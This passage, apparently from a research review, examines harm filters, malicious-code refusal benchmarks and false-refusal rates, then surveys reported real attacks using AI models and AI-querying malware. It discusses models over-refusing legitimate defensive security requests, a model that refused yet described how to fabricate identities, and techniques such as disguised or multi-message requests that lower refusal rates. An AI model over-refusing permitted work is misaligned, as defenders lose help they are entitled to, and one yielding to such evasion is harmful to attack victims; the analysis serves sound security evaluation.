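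Users would soon complain if an organisation blocked a third of their legitimate requests. The rate in ordinary use could be much lower, since most everyday requests look nothing like an attack, but F1 alone doesn't show how often legitimate requests are blocked.

The filters are also better at detecting harm than at classifying it by domain. When the largest filter had to pick the right domains, its F1 averaged across domains was 91.51% on the researchers' own requests and 76.20% on the outside set, leaving out a domain with only two examples in the latter. These averages don't show how well the filter recognises malicious code in particular. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they built the taxonomy, the training data and two of the three tests themselves, which may have inflated the results on those two.

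Every filter in the family processes one turn of text at a time, so it can't connect a series of harmless-looking requests or interpret an image. It would probably catch the login-page request only because the user states the purpose in words. Chang and colleagues argue that categories of harm stay the same across text, images, audio and video, but that detecting them is a different technical problem in each. Ying and colleagues' benchmark gives the first claim limited support, since they could turn their requests into speech, in male and female voices, without changing the taxonomy.

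A filter's score depends on the risk categories used to test it. Llama Guard 3, which Meta released in 2024, scored 67.66% on Li and colleagues' requests. It scored 85.23% after they trained small additional classifiers on their own data, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Some of its original weakness was therefore due to a mismatch between Meta's categories and theirs. In Kang and colleagues' tests, Llama Guard 3 scored 81.6% on cybersecurity and 13.8% on code generation. All 19 filters in that study did better on cybersecurity than on code generation, so a developer who merged the two domains would report a lower score for each filter than for cybersecurity alone.

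## How often do models refuse to write malicious code?

Published refusal rates for malicious code range from below 1% to above 90%. Models differ considerably in how readily they refuse, but much of the spread comes from the tests, which use different requests, models and definitions of refusal. A refusal rate also doesn't measure how often the same model turns away people doing legitimate security work, or whether the code it does write would run.

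### Thirteen collections of test requests

Most of these tests start with a prompt corpus, a fixed collection of requests that researchers put to models. In their review, Young and Moody compared thirteen corpora released between July 2023 and October 2025. They searched five databases of papers in early May 2026 and followed up the references they found. They included a corpus if it was public or described in detail, targeted models that write code or agents that run it, and tested whether they decline requests for working malicious software. They left out tests of accidentally insecure code, multiple-choice tests of security knowledge and general collections of jailbreaks. They added one corpus, ASTRA, after the search ended because its lead author wrote to them.

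Two of the thirteen sets, AdvBench and JailbreakBench, only partly fit these rules. Only 129 of AdvBench's 520 requests ask for code, and about ten of JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests concern malware or hacking. Young and Moody say the sets range from 100 to 12,662 requests, but the 100 counts all of JailbreakBench's requests. If only requests related to malicious code are counted, the smallest set has about ten.

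CySecBench and MalwareBench both contain many similar requests. Language models wrote CySecBench's 12,662 requests from a list of 657 terms, or about 19 requests per term. MalwareBench's 3,520 requests are all reworkings of 320 handwritten originals. A model that reliably recognises one request will probably recognise many similar ones, so the effective size of these tests is smaller than the totals suggest.

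The corpora also sort malware in different ways. Young and Moody merged the corpora's lists into 22 categories and estimated how many requests fell into each. Trojans, spyware, ransomware, network attacks, information theft and phishing each appear in at least seven corpora. Attacks on firmware, internet-connected devices and the supply chain (tampering with software before it reaches the victim) hardly appear. The estimates are rough because some corpora publish no breakdown, and Young and Moody assumed an even spread for those. Still, refusal rates from these corpora mostly measure how models respond to requests for familiar kinds of malware.

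Fewer phishing requests test refusal than the total suggests, because about 1,200 of them come from Scam2Prompt. Those requests look innocent and a model should usually fulfil them, so refusing one does not count as a success.

None of the thirteen corpora reports a statistic such as Fleiss' kappa for how consistently judges labelled responses as refusals. Young and Moody consider this the clearest gap in the field. It matters when an AI judge reads each response, but less for a corpus such as RedCode, which uses scripts to check what an agent did. Young and Moody also write that no corpus offers human labels for checking an AI judge, but their own account of MalwareBench seems to contradict this. Its researchers had three experts label 300 responses and found that GPT-4o matched the experts 80.3% of the time, compared with 67% for GPT-4o-mini and 69% for Llama-3.3-70B. With errors this common,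 switching judges could change a model's score by more than the difference between two competing models.

### Results from 2024 and 2025

RMCBench, released in 2024, was the first benchmark built specifically to measure resistance to requests for malicious code. According to Young and Moody, it tested 11 models with 473 requests, and the models refused 28.71% of them. They refused 40.36% of requests made in words, but only 11.52% of requests to continue or convert existing code.

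The overall refusal rate depends on how many requests of each kind the researchers wrote. Judging from the three percentages, about 60% of the requests were in words. With an even split, the models would have refused about 26% without behaving any differently.

A model might miss the harm more easily in code because the purpose of code is rarely explicit, or because the model's safety training consisted mostly of requests in ordinary language. However, RedCode, also from 2024, found that agents were less likely to reject a risky operation described in ordinary language than one given as code. It tested 19 models as agents, with 4,050 cases in which the agent had to run something risky and 160 requests to write harmful software. Both results can be right, because continuing a program is a different task from running one. Together, they show that models are not always more likely to accept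 harmful requests in code.

The agents in RedCode also rejected risky operations on the operating system more often than they rejected code that was merely faulty. This may be because models react to recognisable signs of danger, such as a command that deletes files, and faulty code has fewer of these signs.

In 2025, MalwareBench tested a larger group of 29 models. On average, they refused 60.93% of its 320 plain requests, but only 39.92% once the researchers disguised the requests. The refusal rate for plain requests is therefore a poor guide to how a model would respond to a user who disguises what they are asking for.

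The table also shows results for two other corpora from 2025. MOCHA contains malware requests, some of them spread over a conversation. CIRCLE contains requests for code that would use up the memory, disk space or processing power of the workspace where the model runs its programs.

| Corpus | What the models received | Models tested | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMCBench | Requests in words | 11 | 40.36% |
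| RMCBench | Code to continue or convert | 11 | 11.52% |
| MalwareBench | Plain requests | 29 | 60.93% |
| MalwareBench | Disguised requests | 29 | 39.92% |
| MOCHA | Malware requests, in one message or several | 20 | 2.5% to 54.5%, depending on the model |
| CIRCLE | Requests that would overload the model's own workspace | 7 | 0.5% for GPT-4.1, 7.1% for o4-mini |

The CIRCLE rates are probably the least worrying in the table, even though they look alarming. The system at risk belongs to the company that runs the model, and that company can limit how much memory a program may use. Some of CIRCLE's requests also look harmless by design, and a model could reasonably accept those.

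In MOCHA, spreading a request for malicious code over several messages lowered one model's refusal rate by 54.1 percentage points. Only one of the thirteen corpora tests this properly, although ordinary users also talk to chatbots over several messages.

### Current models

Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026) reports refusal rates for four recent models. It introduces Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with stricter and looser safeguards. Anthropic tested each model as a coding agent on 61 malicious requests and 61 permitted ones, repeating every request ten times. The malicious requests included malware, code for flooding a website with traffic, and software for monitoring people without their consent. The permitted ones included testing websites for flaws and analysing the results of a penetration test.

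In a separate test, the models had control of a computer and were given 112 harmful tasks. The tasks covered surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse, so they only partly belong to this risk category.

| Model | Malicious coding requests refused | Permitted security requests helped with | Harmful computer tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | 98.4% | 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.6% | 99.7% | 93.8% |
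| Claude Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | 96.9% | 84.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.7% | 99.0% | 85.7% |

Opus 5 refused the fewest malicious coding requests but more harmful computer tasks than the other models, so neither test alone would show which model is the most cautious. The differences are also small. The models 0.4 points apart differ by two or three runs out of 610, and Anthropic rightly calls them comparable. The gap of about seven points between Opus 5 and the others is roughly four requests out of 61.

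A refusal rate of 90.3% can describe two different models. One refuses 55 of the 61 requests every time and accepts the other six nearly every time. The other accepts each request about once in ten attempts. A user who asked the second model for the same thing ten times would have about a 64% chance of getting it at least once, if the attempts were independent. Asking the first model again would hardly help. The average alone doesn't distinguish the two models, but Anthropic could tell them apart because it ran each request ten times.

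Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. This is a weakness in a model used for security work, where the right response often depends on whether the user is authorised. A test of plainly malicious requests would not detect it.

These figures describe the trained models. Anthropic ran the coding test without the extra safeguards that may apply when customers use the product, and those safeguards can change the result completely. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explained that, under Fable 5's safeguards, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer some queries instead. Anthropic tuned the safeguards cautiously, so they would sometimes catch harmless requests, but they took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

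*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, an outside testing company, found a much higher refusal rate, nearly 100%, on biology and cybersecurity questions. Both figures can be right because most sessions involve neither subject. Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5, helped with 99.0% of the permitted security requests in Anthropic's coding test. The two tests used different questions, so the comparison is loose, but Fable 5's extra safeguards almost certainly account for most of the gap.

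If another model answers after the first one refuses, it isn't obvious that the case should count as a refusal. Vals AI published two sets of scores for Fable 5, one that included the substitute answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. For malicious code, a tester would also have to check the substitute answer, because the weaker model might comply.

Anthropic loosened the safeguards somewhat for Fable 5.1. They let any user search source code for vulnerabilities and block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch, though they still take effect more often than Opus 5's. On 9 November, Anthropic announced the next versions, again offering one model widely and a less restricted one to vetted organisations (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The September figures, though recent, therefore describe the previous version.

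### Why the rates can't be compared

Models may well have become more careful in the two years between RMCBench's 28.71% and Anthropic's 90%, but the two tests are too different for these figures to establish that. RMCBench's figure is an average across 11 models from several developers, and some of its requests consisted of code. Anthropic tested its own models on its own requests, with instructions written for its own coding product.

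Even with the same model, the mixture of requests can change the result a great deal. Suppose a model refuses 95% of knowledge requests, which ask for an explanation, and 40% of code requests, which ask for a program. If k is the share of knowledge requests in a corpus, the model's overall refusal rate is:

refusal rate = 95% × k + 40% × (1 − k)

A model that refuses 95% of requests for knowledge and 40% of requests for code would have an overall refusal rate of 84% (76% + 8%) on a corpus that is four-fifths knowledge requests. The same model's rate would fall to 51% (19% + 32%) if four-fifths of the requests were for code.

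The mixture can also reverse a ranking. A second model that refused 70% of both kinds of request would score 70% on either corpus. That is higher than the first model's score on one corpus, but 14 points lower on the corpus with more knowledge requests, even though the second model is clearly safer for someone worried about working malware.

Real corpora differ even more in their share of code than the invented ones. Young and Moody labelled eight and found that four, including RMCBench and MalwareBench, were more than 99% code, while AdvBench was about a quarter code. The first model in the example would score about 81% on AdvBench and about 40% on RMCBench.

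This matters more for models with a larger gap between their two refusal rates. In an unpublished test of thirteen coding models, Young and Moody found that the models refused knowledge requests more often, by between 4.5 and 71.8 percentage points depending on the model. Moving from one invented corpus to the other would change the score by less than three points for the model with the smallest gap and by 43 points for the model with the largest. Young and Moody describe the two sets of requests as matched, but nobody else can check how well they match until the study is published.

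Reusing an older benchmark's requests removes one difference between studies, but others remain. JAWS-Bench (2025) gave 182 of RMCBench's natural-language requests to seven models working as coding agents, which accepted 61% on average. The remaining 39% or so is close to the 40.36% refusal rate RMCBench reported the year before. The models may still have improved, because JAWS-Bench also found that turning a model into an agent made attacks succeed about 1.6 times as often, which could easily have hidden any improvement.

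Another problem with publishing a corpus is that developers can train on it. MOCHA found that training on its requests improved refusal by up to 36% on its own test and up to 32.4% on other tests, without making the models worse at ordinary coding. The gain on other tests suggests that the models learned more than a list of forbidden requests, but a model's score on a well-known corpus may still overstate how well it would handle unpublished requests.

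The most trustworthy comparisons are between versions of a model on the same test. Anthropic reports, for example, that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests to its coding agent much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did. In the same test, Sonnet 5 also declined more requests that it should have accepted, which a refusal rate for malicious requests doesn't measure.

### False refusal

A model that declined everything would have a perfect refusal rate and be useless. CyberSecEval 2, the 2024 edition of Meta's security tests, therefore introduced the false refusal rate. Young and Moody describe it as a measure of how often a model declines harmless security requests that resemble malicious ones:

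false refusal rate = harmless requests declined / harmless requests made

The harmless requests used to measure false refusals need to resemble malicious ones. Researchers would learn little from a question about choosing a strong password, because almost any model will answer it. A request to explain a suspicious program found on a company's server is a better test. But a set of such borderline requests will produce a higher false refusal rate than everyday use would, and harder sets will produce higher rates than easier ones. False refusal rates from different tests are therefore no easier to compare than refusal rates for malicious requests.

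*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) avoids part of this problem by using real requests from people defending systems in an officially approved competition. Across 2,390 conversations, models refused 12.2% of the time. A model described as safety-focused refused 19.5% of the time, a frontier model 10.2% and an open-source model 6.6%. A defender short on time might well switch to a less careful model if one in five requests were refused.

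In one study, models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of similar requests without them. The study concludes that models seem to react to vocabulary rather than intention, even when the user states that the work is authorised. Models can't verify that statement, so it is understandable that they ignore it, but reacting to the word "payload" is harder to defend because people who analyse attacks can hardly avoid using it.

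However, alarming words explain fewer of the refusals than the study's emphasis on them suggests. If the two groups together make up all 2,390 conversations, the percentages imply that only about 5% of the requests contained such words, and that these requests produced about 37 of the 291 refusals. If developers trained the models to treat these requests like the rest, about 23 refusals would disappear and about 268 would remain.

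Even a low false refusal rate can affect many people, because most users are honest. If 100 of every 10,000 security requests were malicious, then at the rates Anthropic reports for Mythos 5.1, the model would refuse about 90 of them and fail to help with about 158 of the 9,900 legitimate ones. At the 12.2% rate from the competition, about 1,200 legitimate requests would fail. In both cases, most of the requests turned away would be legitimate. The 1% share of malicious requests is an assumption, and a high enough share would reverse this result.

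A model can err by helping with malicious requests or by refusing permitted ones, and a developer can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other, as with Sonnet 5. A better model can apparently reduce one without increasing the other, presumably because it is better at telling the requests apart. In Anthropic's table, Mythos 5 refused as many malicious requests as Sonnet 5 but helped with 99.0% of the permitted ones, compared with 96.9% for Sonnet 5.

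False refusals can also affect research on refusal. When Young and Moody asked five models to sort requests into code and knowledge, one of the services they used blocked 123 of the 6,675 requests under its content policy. The task was only to label the requests, not to write malware. The company hosting the model blocked these requests, so they shouldn't be counted as refusals by the model.

### Refusing, complying and producing a program that works

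A model that does not refuse a request for malicious code may still produce nothing useful. It may misunderstand the request, write a harmless imitation or return code that crashes. The share of requests that produce working malware may therefore be lower than 100% minus the refusal rate.

MalwareBench grades answers as well as counting refusals. Young and Moody describe a scale of four levels, from an irrelevant answer to complete malicious code. The distinction matters for the benchmark's 29 models, the smallest of which has only 350 million parameters. A model that small would struggle to write a substantial program, so a low refusal rate would reflect its training more than the danger it poses.

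JAWS-Bench checks each response in four stages: whether the agent complied, whether the result carried out the attack, whether the code was correctly formed, and whether it ran. Agents accepted 61% of the 182 requests taken from RMCBench, and the code ran from start to finish in 27% of cases. If both figures are shares of all the requests, fewer than half of the accepted requests produced a program that ran. In a harder setting, agents had to complete malicious projects with several files. Attacks succeeded about 75% of the time by the benchmark's own measure, but only 32% of the results were ready to use immediately.

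A test that only measures compliance can make the danger look more than twice as large as one that runs the code. But the lower figure may understate the danger. A person with some programming skill could repair a program that fails because of a missing file, and an agent might repair it without being asked.

A program that runs without an error on a test machine can still fail against a real target, where a malware scanner might block it or staff might notice it. None of the four stages covers whether a program works against a defended system.

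To measure harm, RedCode instead submits the malicious software that models write to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many malware scanners. This is quicker and more consistent than asking an expert to read each program, but the scanners can miss unfamiliar malware. The measure is therefore least reliable for new programs that get past every scanner, which would worry security teams most. These would score as harmless, and so lower than a crude copy of well-known malware.

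Even with that limitation, RedCode found that more capable models such as GPT-4 wrote more sophisticated and effective harmful software than weaker ones. Two models with the same refusal rate can therefore pose different risks, and a new version of a model may be more dangerous than the old one even if it refuses just as often. For example, if both versions refuse 90% of the same malicious requests, but twice as many of the new version's programs run, the number of working malicious programs doubles.

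A model can also refuse a request and still provide harmful information. In its election tests, Anthropic found a case in which Mythos 5.1 repeatedly declined to build a list of supporters with fabricated identities but described how someone could construct one. A judge that checked only for a refusal would have marked the answer as safe. The same could happen with code if a model declined to write a program but explained its design in enough detail for another model to write it.

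## What misuse has been recorded in real attacks?

Researchers write the requests in a refusal test, so the results can't show what criminals and spies ask a model for, or what they do with the answers. Most public evidence about real attacks comes from companies that run models or sell security. Over the past year, these companies have described government spies, extortion gangs and a lone activist using AI against real organisations. Nearly every account depends on one company's records, which cover only part of the attack.

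### What each observer can see

Model developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI can read what the user of a banned account asked for and what the model produced, so they have the best evidence of what AI contributed. They know much less about what happened to the victim, and they can't see misuse by anyone who uses another company's model or runs an open model privately. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) acknowledges that attackers may use different models at different points in an operation, in which case each developer sees only part of the operation.

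Stolen access makes attackers harder to spot. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an activist who worked for a month entirely with stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. The activist's requests reached Anthropic mixed in with requests from the keys' real owners.

A security firm can examine files and the computers that run its product, so it can tell whether a program reached a customer and whether the product blocked it. But it usually can't see how the author wrote the program, and has to infer any role an AI model played from clues in the code.

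Incident responders investigate after a break-in and can study each victim in depth, including anything the attacker left behind, but they miss victims who never notice the attack or never ask for help. Mandiant, Google's incident response unit, has a large sample for the field. Its *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. The foreword confirms that attackers are adopting AI but stresses the human and systemic failures that let them in.

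| Observer | What it sees | What it misses | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Accounts, requests and answers | Other models, some stolen access, much of the harm | Showing that its models are capable and its safeguards work |
| Security firm | Files and protected computers | How the author wrote a file, other firms' customers | Selling detection products |
| Incident responder | One victim in depth | Victims who don't notice or don't call | Selling investigations and advice |

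Google develops Gemini, sells security products and owns Mandiant, and its threat reports combine evidence from all three. This gives it an unusually wide view, but each business also gives it a reason to want attention. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), for example, announced its latest findings together with a Gemini-based product to defend against such attacks.

A company's commercial interest can affect which findings it publishes and how it words the headline, even if the findings are true. Anthropic, for example, found no cyber misuse of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, and credits Mythos's safeguards with greatly reducing the model's ability to perform harmful tasks. The safeguards may well deserve the credit, but Anthropic released Mythos only in April 2026, four months into the period its report covers, and it can only report the misuse it detected.

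### Malware that consults a model

Some newer malware queries a language model while running and acts on the answer, whereas ordinary malware carries its instructions with it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) described attackers deploying malware that queries a model in active operations, and called this a "new operational phase" of AI abuse.

The clearest example is the malware PROMPTSTEAL. Google Cloud's *AI risk and resilience* reports that the Russian state group APT28 used it against Ukraine, and that this was the first time Google saw malware query a model in a live operation. Mandiant investigated another case, where a credential stealer called QUIETVAULT used an AI tool on the victim's computer.

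Other examples are less impressive. Securitricks' *Analyzing the Current State of AI Use in Malware* (2026) describes two malware samples examined by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. One was a data stealer whose connection to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo didn't work, which the researchers called "AI theater". The other used a model to check whether a computer was safe to infect before proceeding.

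The security company ESET took a program called PromptLock for an active threat, but researchers at New York University had written it as a demonstration, according to NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection*. A company that collects files can see what a program does, but it cannot always tell who wrote it or whether they meant to use it in an attack.

PROMPTSPY, an Android backdoor that ESET also discovered, is the recorded case most similar to the screen-operating agents tested in laboratories. It uses a Gemini model to work out where to tap on the victim's screen, but it gives the model a written description of the screen, so the model doesn't need to read images. Google disabled the operators' infrastructure and found no app containing PROMPTSPY in its store, but did not say how many phones were infected.

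Unlike ordinary malware, malware that sends questions to an AI model may depend on a developer who can refuse the requests or close the account. Whoever wrote PROMPTSPY apparently expected this, because they made its access codes replaceable.

### From help with tasks to unattended attacks

Google's reports from early 2026 mostly describe attackers using AI as an assistant. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) found that attackers had become more productive at reconnaissance, social engineering and malware development. The May edition (2026) noted that malicious users, like other users, mostly want help from a model with research and troubleshooting.

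The May edition also described the first zero-day exploit, an attack on a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about, that Google believes an attacker developed with AI. Criminal groups planned to use it against many targets at once. It would have let them bypass two-factor authentication in a popular tool for managing computers, although they would still have needed a valid username and password. No victims are known, and Google thinks its warning to the tool's maker may have prevented the attack.

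Google has "high confidence" that a model helped to find the flaw and turn it into a working exploit. Much of its evidence is the style of the exploit code, which was full of explanatory notes and had a textbook layout and a made-up severity score. These are good signs that a model wrote the code, but they are weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the exploit. Google adds that the flaw was a mistaken assumption in the software's logic, which current models are good at finding. That makes discovery by AI plausible, though people find such mistakes too. Google doesn't think the criminals used Gemini, so it had no account records that could show whether a model found the flaw.

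In September, Google described a financially motivated attacker who broke into an organisation's cloud systems, according to CyberInsider. The attacker used AI agents to build and launch a campaign that stole thousands of other people's credentials. The agents managed the work and fixed errors without continuous human input. Google considered the attack's speed and the agents' independence significant because the hacking techniques were familiar.

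The campaign took less than six hours, but press accounts differ on what that includes. CyberInsider counts building and launching it. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* also counts the theft, and ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* seems to include the first break-in. None of them gives a time for a similar campaign without AI. Six hours sounds very fast for building such a system from nothing, but less so for starting tools the attacker already had.

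Google also found a server with a separate AI-driven system that had organised more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including access codes for cloud and AI services. At that point, Google had not seen attackers use a fully autonomous system to both find zero-days and exploit them against real targets. A China-linked espionage group had tried, without success, to build an agent for exploring targets.

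Two months later, Google announced what its analysts believe was the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that the attackers used a system Google calls "exploit_agent". The system checks for security updates to widely used software, identifies the flaws they fix, and attacks sites that haven't installed them. Stolen data on the attackers' server appeared to come from French media, entertainment and education websites. Google attributed the attack to Russian speakers based on comments in the code, but didn't name a group or government.

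This goes further than the six-hour campaign, but it doesn't quite overturn September's negative finding, because the system attacked flaws that software makers had already found and fixed, not zero-days. An organisation that had installed the update in time would have been safe from that attack.

The attack may have run "without a human in the loop", but somebody still built the system and decided to use it. Google rates the threat as having reached "Stage 5" on its scale, which according to Mancini (2026), in *Google*, means that AI carries out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved. The two descriptions are compatible if a person sets the system up and then leaves it to run. One of the attackers' files supports this reading, since it contains instructions for the user on where to enter access codes.

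Google's November figures also include 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August, compared with a monthly rate of 11 earlier in the year and an average of eight a month in 2025. AI may have contributed to the rise, but the count doesn't separate flaws that attackers found with a model from the rest, and one month is a short period. Google also saw hundreds of supposed exploits appear within days of two security updates in October. Most were probably AI-generated, and most didn't work.

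### What Anthropic found in its accounts

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The report describes these cases as the most notable and novel, not as typical misuse, so they can show what attackers have managed to do but not how often they do it.

In the best-known case, a group used Claude at every stage of its operations, from choosing phishing targets to organising stolen data. Its methods and targets match public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state-linked espionage group. Anthropic identified more than 20 targeted organisations, including government ministries, embassies and arms companies, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

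"Targeted" can mean anything from appearing in the group's plans to losing data, so the recorded thefts are more informative. The group took email from at least eight organisations and exported whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone parts. It took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government technology authority. It also took over WhatsApp accounts, and its targets included at least two former senior Ukrainian officials. It compromised at least three hotel Wi-Fi providers in order to reach particular guests.

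Criminals suspected of belonging to ShinyHunters, a collective known for large data thefts and extortion, used Claude on a bigger scale. One breach of a technology provider yielded more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records. Another attacker got into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Over 34 hours that attacker also collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, or about one a minute, from more than 40 organisations. AI agents did nearly all the work. (At an energy company the criminals said that they could control customers' car chargers, but that is only their claim.)

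A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates targeted about fifty organisations. It stole student data from an education company and citizens' names and addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. The group also had agents search security products for new flaws around the clock. One of these efforts produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Someone still has to check such findings, though the group confirmed several flaws in its own laboratory.

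The activist with the stolen keys was a French speaker who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the activist broke into at least 14. In one attack, the activist took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions, then built a search engine that let anyone look up people connected to a political movement by name. Because the activist worked alone, this case is better evidence of a change in who can attack than another theft by an established gang would be.

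Anthropic concludes that AI has removed the gap in labour and tools that used to separate government hackers from individuals. Its cases show that individuals and small groups can now run large campaigns, but not how much of that is due to AI, because Anthropic had no similar attackers without AI for comparison. ShinyHunters was already stealing data on a large scale before these cases, and one of the Chinese students had interned at a security company.

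Anthropic notes that several of the most serious breaches came from operations in which a person directed every step. Autonomy makes attacks cheaper and faster, but attacks can do great damage without it. People still chose most of the targets and decided how to make money from the results.

Anthropic's analysis of 832 accounts that it banned for breaking its cyber rules between March 2025 and March 2026 comes closer to typical cases. It found that high-risk users stood out less by their technical skill than by how they coordinated AI's work. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), the most common use was offensive tooling, including malware, at 67.3% of the accounts, or about 560.

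That makes malicious code the most common kind of cyber misuse that Anthropic caught, though it may not be the most common kind that occurs. Requests for malware are relatively easy to recognise, while a phishing email can look like any other email, so phishers may be less likely to lose their accounts.

### What OpenAI reported

OpenAI's 2026 reports contain little about malware. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) has case studies on scams, covert influence campaigns and the targeting of individuals. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) covers two influence campaigns and no intrusions. This does not mean that hackers had stopped using ChatGPT, because OpenAI chooses which cases to publish and these reports were mainly about other subjects.

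OpenAI's cyber cases from October 2025 are more useful. *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes accounts linked to Russian-speaking criminals who wanted help with malware and credential-stealing programs. OpenAI made the link from evidence of their activities that the criminals had posted in a Telegram channel. In a second case with the same main title, OpenAI banned Korean-language accounts that sought help with malware. Their activity overlapped with phishing against South Korean diplomatic missions that the security company Trellix had reported earlier.

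A third set of accounts used ChatGPT for phishing and scripting. OpenAI (2025) found that their activity overlapped with groups tracked by the security companies Proofpoint and Volexity, and that their targets matched Chinese intelligence interests. In at least one case, the email address behind a ChatGPT account was reportedly also used to send phishing messages. This is unusually good evidence because it links a particular ChatGPT user to a particular attack.

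That autumn, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found overall that attackers were adding AI to their existing ways of working, mostly to save time and avoid errors, rather than building new ones around it. Anthropic reported something different a month later. Qasim (2025), in *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign*, recounts how attackers used Claude to automate large parts of an espionage campaign against government agencies, technology companies, banks and chemical manufacturers. They breached only a small number of these targets. Both reports may be accurate, since each company was describing its own users.

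### How often AI malware reaches real computers

Account activity shows what people ask AI models for, but finding out whether the resulting malware reaches anyone requires data from victims' computers. The main attempt to do this is Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026). It began with 405 distinct files connected with AI, collected from Palo Alto Networks' own analysis service, VirusTotal and published research. The researchers then searched records from customers' computers and found 12 of the files, or 3%.

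The other 393 were mostly demonstrations by researchers, files that companies had submitted to test their defences, and ordinary malware with an AI-themed name. Several of the demonstrations could not have earned a criminal any money, because they used a ransom address from which nobody can collect payment.

The researchers deliberately defined "connected with AI" broadly. A file qualified if AI was part of how it worked, how it reached victims or how criminals branded it, so a program that secretly mined cryptocurrency could be included because its filename contained "ChatGPT". All of these files are malicious code under the usual definition, but many do not involve anyone misusing a model.

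Unit 42 found 12 files with some link to AI on customers' computers, but perhaps only eight have good evidence of AI authorship. Those eight are all versions of FunkSec, a ransomware program and the only case for which Unit 42 cites several researchers who judged that a model had partly written the code. Unit 42's text counts seven versions, but its list has eight, which is the number needed to reach 12. The other four files were a fake recipe app, a fake Dropbox installer, a data stealer and a file disguised as part of a Chinese security product. Unit 42 included the last of these because criminals had delivered it alongside AI-branded lures.

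The 3% is also a share of distinct files, not a success rate, so a program that reached one computer counts as much as one that reached thousands. The fake recipe app turned up at more than 50 organisations and set off over 9,600 alerts, but it is one file among 405. Unit 42 also gives no comparable figure for ordinary malware. Many ordinary samples in public collections are also old files, tests or experiments that never reach one company's customers. If 3% of ordinary samples turned up on the same computers, AI samples would be no less likely to reach them than ordinary ones.

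The sample excludes malware that a model wrote but nobody recognised as model-written. A careful criminal could remove the signs that researchers look for, and careful criminals are presumably also better at reaching victims, so the study could miss the cases that matter most.

The study's most serious limitation is the age of its data. Unit 42 published it in August 2026, but the records from customers' computers run only from December 2024 to June 2025. They include nothing from the period of Google's reports on malware that queries a model or of Anthropic's 2026 cases.

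Still, as the study points out, a large number of AI-linked samples in a public malware collection is not evidence of a large number of attacks. Unit 42's products blocked the files that did reach customers, using the same methods that catch ordinary malware.

### Which kinds of misuse are well documented?

A case is well documented if someone observed the AI being used, someone confirmed the harm, and the evidence does not all come from the same company. Few cases meet that standard. The table sorts the main cases by the kinds of misuse in this category, although several fit more than one row.

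| Misuse | Case | Recorded outcome | Evidence that AI took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Group linked to Midnight Blizzard | Email taken from at least eight organisations | Anthropic's account records |
| Phishing | Chinese-language ChatGPT users | Phishing messages sent | OpenAI's account records |
| Session theft | Suspected ShinyHunters affiliate | Over 2,100 sets of login tokens | Anthropic's account records |
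| Credential theft | Six-hour campaign | Thousands of credentials | Mandiant's investigation |
| Authentication bypass | French-speaking activist | At least four websites entered | Anthropic's account records |
| Authentication bypass | Two-factor exploit | Possibly prevented | Style of the code and type of flaw |
| Malware | FunkSec | Eight versions found on customers' computers | Judgement of several researchers |
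| Malware | PROMPTSTEAL | Used against Ukraine | The program consults a model |
| Exploit development | exploit_agent | Data from French websites | The attackers' system and files |

Phishing is the best-documented misuse. In the Midnight Blizzard case, Anthropic observed the group using Claude, and Microsoft had independently described part of the same operation, the hotel Wi-Fi attacks, in July 2026. News stories such as Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) repeat Anthropic's account, so they aren't a second source. Even so, nobody has published click rates, and the phishing trials remain the only evidence on how persuasive AI-written messages are.

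Theft of sessions and credentials is also fairly well documented, and the amounts stolen are large. Much of it took place at companies that stored login tokens for many customers, so a customer could lose a session without ever clicking on a bad link.

There is little evidence on authentication bypass. The activist's attack is the strongest evidence, because Anthropic saw Claude help develop an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a common program for running websites. The exploit gave the activist administrator access without a valid login at four or more sites. Google's two-factor case has no known victim, and the evidence that AI played a part in it is indirect.

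One criminal group in Anthropic's report got past identity checks by luring people to lookalike websites, where the victims completed a genuine check with their own faces and documents. The group then took over the verified session. A better deepfake detector would not have stopped this, because the faces were real.

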